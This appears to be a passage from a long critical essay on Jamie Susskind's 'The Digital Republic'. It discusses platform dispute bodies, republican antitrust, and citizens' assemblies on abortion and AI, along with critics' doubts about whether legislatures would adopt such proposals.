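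A legislature can instead rule on particular kinds of data, as the EU has done for the practice in the patent. Under its revised consumer credit directive, whose rules began to apply on 20 November 2026, lenders may not use information from social networks to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. A bank can obey that rule without guessing what a tribunal will think. But the rule took effect 11 years after the patent and doesn't help the driver with the Hotmail address. Having both would probably be best, with specific bans on practices legislators have decided to prohibit and a broad test for those they haven't considered.

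### Europe's dispute bodies

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, created something close to tribunals for decisions about content. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends their account, the user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. So can someone who reported a post that the platform left up. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the fees. The body should normally decide within 90 days.

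According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Outside reviewers therefore often disagree with the platforms, though platforms may be wrong less than half the time overall, since users presumably appeal against the decisions that look worst. Platforms make millions of moderation decisions in the EU every week, so these bodies review only a tiny fraction of them.

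The bodies cannot bind the platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith. A user who wins still depends on the platform's willingness to comply, so the scheme falls short of Susskind's domination principle. It also covers only content and accounts, so the nurse could not use it against the bank.

Van Loo, in *Tech Platforms as Tribunals*, proposes regulating how firms themselves handle complaints. He points out that American law already requires credit reporting companies to investigate when a consumer says information in a report is wrong, and credit card companies to follow set procedures when a customer disputes a charge. Companies under such duties still innovate and earn high profits.

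The patent shows a weakness in duties built around one person's file. If the bank refused the nurse a loan because of a mistake in a friend's record, the friend would have to dispute the mistake, and might never learn that it had affected the nurse.

Van Loo wants an administrative agency to adapt the rules for technology companies and drop those that prove too cumbersome. He accepts that some automation will be necessary to handle the volume, and that platforms facing intense competition may not need the rules. He also agrees with critics that resolving disputes will do little by itself to reduce the wider harm platforms do to society.

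### Competition law and political power

Republican antitrust is competition law that weighs political and social power as well as price and economic harm. Susskind told Digital Trends that anyone assessing a merger should consider media diversity and how much the merger would concentrate political and social power.

Suppose a social network wanted to buy the nurse's bank. A conventional merger authority would ask whether borrowers would pay more or have fewer lenders. It might also worry that the network would withhold data from rival banks. Since the network doesn't lend money, the authority could easily approve the deal. A republican authority would also ask whether the company that hosts people's friendships should be able to penalise them for who their friends are. It could block the merger even if it would make loans cheaper. Susskind would sometimes also put such questions to a citizens'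 jury.

Susskind told Bristol Ideas that sometimes the best way to deal with unaccountable power is to break it up, but he did not say when. His principles suggest that a break-up makes sense when a company's power comes from its size or from owning several important things, and when duties and inspection can't make it answerable. A break-up would do much less to limit a lender's power over one borrower. If a court split the bank into five and each new bank still looked at friends' ratings, all five would refuse the nurse.

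American judges ask a narrower question. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted Meta to give up Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, whether or not it had one in the past. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that these apps compete with Meta for the same users. Only 17 percent of the time users spent on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, went to looking at content from friends.

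A republican would consider much of this irrelevant. Competition from TikTok gives Meta a reason to treat users well, but it doesn't make Zuckerberg answer to them for how he shapes public discussion. Selling Instagram would have divided his power with a second owner without making either of them more accountable.

Susskind could have defended calling a law with these aims antitrust, though some people will dispute the label. Instead he told Democracy Paradox, "I don't care what you call it," so long as the government or regulators have the power. Senator John Sherman, arguing for the 1890 act that still governs American monopoly cases, said that a people who would not endure "a king as a political power" should not endure one over production and trade. Consumer prices and output became antitrust's dominant concern only in the late 1970s. Richard Thompson, another Goodreads reviewer, criticizes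 Susskind's ideas on antitrust and enforcement as a retread of Progressive Era thinking, but the resemblance also suggests that they can fairly be called antitrust.

The objection about discretion is more serious. Economists can roughly estimate whether a merger will raise prices, and a court can check their work. Nobody has a comparable measure of political power. When a company that holds American broadcasting licences changes hands, the Federal Communications Commission must decide whether the transfer serves the public interest. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. This broad public interest test gave officials influence over a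 news organisation. Susskind's parsimony principle is supposed to prevent such influence, but republican antitrust would give officials a similar test for many more companies.

British law has a narrower version. Ministers can intervene in a merger on public interest grounds only if the law specifies the ground, as it does for media plurality. In 2018 the competition authority found that 21st Century Fox's bid for full control of Sky would give the Murdoch family too much influence over British news, and it did not have to show that subscription prices would rise. The minister was willing to allow the deal only if Fox sold Sky News. Parliament could add a similar ground for companies that control the main places where people discuss politics online, and require published reasons that a court could review. Ministers would still take the final decision, though, and politicians have a strong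 interest in who owns the news.

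## Citizens' assemblies, and whether legislatures would act

Susskind would sometimes ask ordinary citizens, who do not face re-election, to consider a technology merger before officials decide on it. They would meet as a deliberative mini-public, a group that hears evidence, discusses one question and recommends an answer. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public. Susskind devotes a chapter to mini-publics, which are his most direct way of meeting the democracy principle.

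### How a mini-public works

Organisers usually choose the members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that a panel might have five members or 500, and might sit for a weekend or for six months. A panel of five would be too small to represent a country's population. The members receive information about the question, typically from experts and from campaigners on different sides. They discuss it under rules that give everyone a say and encourage them to listen and look for agreement. They then recommend an answer, often by voting on a text they have written.

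A mini-public, like a criminal jury, consists of citizens chosen at random, but it usually considers what a law or policy should be, not whether one defendant is guilty. A court must normally accept a jury's acquittal, whereas Susskind wants mini-publics to supplement legislatures and politicians, not replace them. Mini-publics also differ from his tech tribunals, in which specialists would decide individual disputes.

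Everyone can vote in a referendum, whether or not they have heard any evidence. Susskind said he was "not wild about referendums", because people talk across each other and then the vote settles the matter. His interviewer, Andrew Kelly, had just described a referendum in which Bristol voted to abolish its elected mayor after little public debate and on a turnout below 29 percent.

At present, Susskind said, lawyers and policymakers "cloistered away in some office" decide whether one technology company may buy another, and he saw no reason why a citizens' jury should not also look at the facts. If a social network wanted to buy the nurse's bank, economists would still estimate the effect on the price of loans, and the jury would advise the competition authority on the social and political questions. An in-depth merger investigation in Britain can last 24 weeks, so a jury could meet for several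 weekends without delaying the decision.

A minister who blocks a media merger may want to punish a critical newspaper. Randomly chosen citizens are much less likely to have such a motive, but the merging companies would have a strong incentive to influence them. When an audience member at Mishcon de Reya asked whether participants should be anonymous, Susskind said that some anonymity might protect them from bribery and that trying to influence them should probably be an offence. He admitted that he hadn't given "an enormous amount of thought" to the legal framework. A merger jury would need such a framework because its members would see confidential information that could move share prices.

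Susskind also suggested requiring people to attend a mini-public once a year, to make them better citizens. Britain has more than 50 million adults, so even with 500 people on each panel, it would need over 100,000 panels a year. Parliament passes only a few dozen acts a year, so nearly all of those panels would have nothing important to decide.

### Ireland and French-speaking Switzerland

Susskind's main example is the Irish assembly on abortion. Since 1983 the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution had given a foetus a right to life equal to that of the pregnant woman, and politicians were deadlocked over it. As The Living Library's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* recounts, parliament convened an assembly with 99 randomly chosen members, who matched the population in age, gender and geography. They heard experts and discussed the question over several months in 2016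 and 2017. Of the members, 64 percent voted to allow abortion for any reason, subject to limits on the length of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied their report, the government called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters chose repeal in May 2018. By the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the assembly. Farrell and colleagues found in *When Mini-Publics and Maxi-Publics Coincide* that most members favoured liberalisation from the outset, though a fair number were undecided, and that the group became more liberal as it deliberated. The referendum result largely matched the assembly's position. Ireland may therefore have been ready for the change already, and the assembly may mainly have shown politicians that it was safe to act, which would still have been useful after decades of avoiding the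 question. Scholars excerpted in The Living Library also warn that the Irish experience may not carry over to larger countries with deep political, ethnic or religious divisions.

Irish voters made the final decision, because only a referendum can amend their constitution. The case is therefore better evidence for deliberating before a referendum than for replacing the referendum with deliberation.

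An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland had a much weaker connection with lawmaking. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 replies to a survey. Of the people who replied, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40.

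Only about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered, and the volunteers differed slightly even from the survey's respondents as a whole. Of the volunteers, 49 percent had a university-level education, against 44 percent of all respondents, and a smaller share placed themselves on the political right. The organisers used a weighted draw to correct for this, but it slightly overcorrected for education, and 15 of the final 40 (38 percent) had been to university. The draw also could not correct for characteristics that nobody had measured, such as how strongly people felt about AI.

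The members spent their first day learning about the subject and agreeing on rules for discussion. They then chose priorities and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, support for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. They did all this without using AI. The centre's project page, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, presents the result as a "compass" for policymakers and civil society. A university asked for the proposals, so no government was bound to answer them, and there is no sign so far that they have changed Swiss policy.

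An assembly in Brussels has a closer link to government because the region organises it. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes a plan for about 65 residents to meet in autumn 2026 and advise the regional government on responsible digital technology. The region's role makes their advice harder to ignore, though the government can still reject it.

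### Could citizens design a tax?

Cohen thinks the idea is too academic to be practical. He writes that he has taken to looking at other subway passengers and wondering how they would manage a policy on taxing data processing. The comparison is a little unfair, since members of a mini-public would get a briefing first. But the tax would be hard for anyone to design, because they would have to define processing, choose between taxing the volume of data and taxing the revenue from it, and decide which country may tax a French user's data on an Irish server.

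One citizens' assembly has produced a more specific tax proposal than Cohen might expect. In 2019 and 2020, the 150 randomly chosen members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, with help from lawyers, proposed a 4 percent levy on dividends at companies that pay out more than €10 million a year. A finance ministry could have worked with that. President Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected the levy because he thought it would discourage investment. The convention met over about nine months, while the Swiss assembly, whose proposals are much vaguer, had four days.

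Even so, it makes sense to divide the work between citizens and officials. A forum post, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that an assembly can develop norms about safety and responsibility, but that diagnosing a technical incident takes specialised knowledge its members don't usually have. By the same reasoning, citizens could decide whether companies should pay for using personal data and who should bear the cost, and officials could then write the rules. Members of parliament already vote on taxes every year, though most couldn't draft a tax on data processing themselves. Susskind seems to accept a similar limit, since the Irish Times reports that he trusts citizens to set the parameters of regulation except in the most specialised technical areas.

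### Recommendations and binding votes

Charles Arthur objects that a citizens' assembly leaves the government with the same choices it had before: do nothing, legislate or regulate. Macron's treatment of the dividend levy supports his objection. Ireland's parliament also had the same choices before and after its assembly, but it seems to have found legislating easier afterwards.

Arthur would rather give a platform's users binding votes. Facebook adopted a version of this in 2009, but a vote bound the company only if 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 it asked users to approve a set of changes, including abolishing the votes. Of the roughly 650,000 people who voted, 88 percent were against, but with a billion users the threshold was around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead.

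A law could set a lower threshold and forbid platforms from abolishing the vote, which would answer Susskind's objection to safeguards that last only as long as the owner likes. Low turnout would be harder to fix. If 650,000 votes were enough, an organised campaign could bind a billion people who had paid no attention. Few users will study a privacy policy to cast one vote among millions, just as few study it before clicking "I agree". A worldwide vote would also put French users under rules that Americans and Indians had chosen, and would exclude people who don't use the platform but whose elections the platform affects.

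Five hundred randomly chosen users would probably represent the billion better than 650,000 volunteers did, as long as most of those invited took part, and they would have time to understand the question. Judging by the Swiss figures, it would be very difficult to get most people to take part without paying them well or making attendance compulsory. The Lowy Institute's *Overcoming digital threats to democracy* proposes similar "platform councils" of average users and technology experts, so that companies, governments and users share responsibility for moderating content.

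Parliament could make a panel's decision binding, which would answer Arthur's objection. But the panel would then hold power without being accountable to anybody. Voters couldn't remove its members, and if the members were anonymous, nobody could criticise them by name. A republican therefore has a good reason to keep mini-publics advisory. A more modest remedy is to require politicians to reply. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, which set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in 2019, must debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

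The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI for the United Kingdom, which would have a parliament to report to. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly, independent of national governments and leading AI companies. Arthur's objection is much stronger against this proposal, because no world legislature exists to act on the assembly's recommendations. A global assembly would also conflict with Susskind's preference for each democracy making its own rules.

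### Would a legislature pass any of this?

Arthur's objection extends to the rest of Susskind's programme, since a legislature would have to create nearly all of his proposed institutions. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, considers Congress too rancorous to make much progress and its members too far behind the technology, and says many of them don't use email. Lobbyists press for light regulation in the name of innovation. The parties agree that something is wrong but disagree about what. The left complains about monopolies and misinformation, and the right about Section 230 and "shadow banning", in which a platform hides a user's posts without saying so.

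Huminski mainly predicts that legislatures would not enact the proposals, which is a separate question from whether the proposals would work. Cohen allowed that disciplining moderators might be a good idea but called it a political nonstarter in America. A proposal could also be enacted and still fail, for example if a parliament voted for an inspectorate and then gave it no money.

Events since 2022 support Huminski more about Washington than about Europe. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have placed a duty of care on platforms, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Congress can pass a narrow bill when the victims are obvious, as it did in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. Britain and the EU have passed much broader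 laws that resemble some of Susskind's proposals. But in November 2025, after companies had complained about the burden, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI law and loosening some EU data protection rules.

The partisan divide may be easier to bridge than Huminski thinks. A conservative who suspects shadow banning and a progressive who fears monopoly both object to a company that doesn't have to explain its decisions, and a right to be told why a platform hid a post would help either of them. They would still disagree about what platforms should remove. Huminski also notes, fairly, that Susskind does not fully engage with how anyone would determine what is true.

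A citizens' assembly might help with deadlock, but politicians have to convene it first. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report, among 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is in government, said the government must set one up. He was still proposing it in November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026). Even in Ireland, politicians have been slow to convene an assembly that could only give advice.

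Public hostility doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to legislation. In the EPFL AI Center's survey, 70 percent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and 12 percent disagreed, though about nine in ten people invited never replied. Huminski suspects that most consumers don't care what companies do with their data. Both could be true, because people may favour a law when surveyed but never think of it when they vote.

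### Would the proposals work?

Ian Leslie thinks the book's subject, digital technology as a whole, is too broad to grasp, since a vending machine and a social network have little in common besides software. Susskind partly agrees. He offers different solutions for different technologies and, as The Irish Times notes, thinks it is a mistake to treat digital technology as a single sector. Leslie's objection applies more strongly to the professional duties, which Susskind sometimes extends to everyone who works in the industry, than to the tribunals, which would hear only high-stakes cases.

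In the review *The Digital Republic*, Su-ming Khoo finds Susskind's remedies "quite familiar" and doubts that European-style rules can work. Khoo calls the GDPR a behemoth that "can hardly be implemented" and that is inadequate against false information in any case. Regulators have used it against the largest firms, however. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, though appeals can delay payment of such fines for years.

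The familiarity of Susskind's proposed inspectorate is a smaller fault, because a legislature can learn from how other inspectorates have failed, which it couldn't do with an untried kind of institution. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that a public body to test technology "shouldn't be controversial", because other industries have them, though at the end of the same answer he called all of his proposals new.

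Khoo puts more hope in what communities build for themselves, such as the Association for Progressive Communications, a network that civil society groups formed in 1990, and the movements for open science and open education. These alternatives reduce a commercial platform's power by making it easier to leave, but they don't help a borrower whose bank has chosen the software.

The political scientists Michael Neblo and Avery White think Susskind underrates what technology lets people do, especially their power to experiment with new ways of living. Even a rule that worked as intended could discourage such experiments. If volunteers needed a certificate before they could open an online community, for example, some would never start. Susskind's parsimony principle limits the state's power, but it would protect such projects only if regulators reserved burdensome requirements for powerful systems.

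John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, welcomes Susskind's refusal to accept technology firms' power as legitimate. Readers can take that view from the book even if no parliament adopts any of its proposals. Huminski, despite his doubts about politics, also thinks the book is a good place to start an overdue debate.

Susskind replies, in a passage of the book that The Irish Times quotes, that the difficulties of good governance are no argument for doing nothing: "They're an argument for doing better." He told Bristol Ideas that the test was whether people could do "something better than what we currently have", not whether the result would be perfect. This is a strong answer to critics who say the institutions would work badly, because even an inspectorate that missed half of all unlawful hiring systems would catch the rest. But it does little to answer Huminski, who expected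 inaction and wasn't recommending it. To answer him, Susskind would have to say which proposal should come first and who would vote for it.

Legislatures often pass laws after a particular tragedy. Molly Russell died at 14 in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm online, and her father became one of the most prominent campaigners for Britain's Online Safety Act. A coroner concluded in 2022 that the material had contributed to her death, and the Act passed the following year. Susskind advises against building rules around a single crisis. That is sensible advice for drafting a law, but if a government waited for a calmer moment, there might be no public demand for one.
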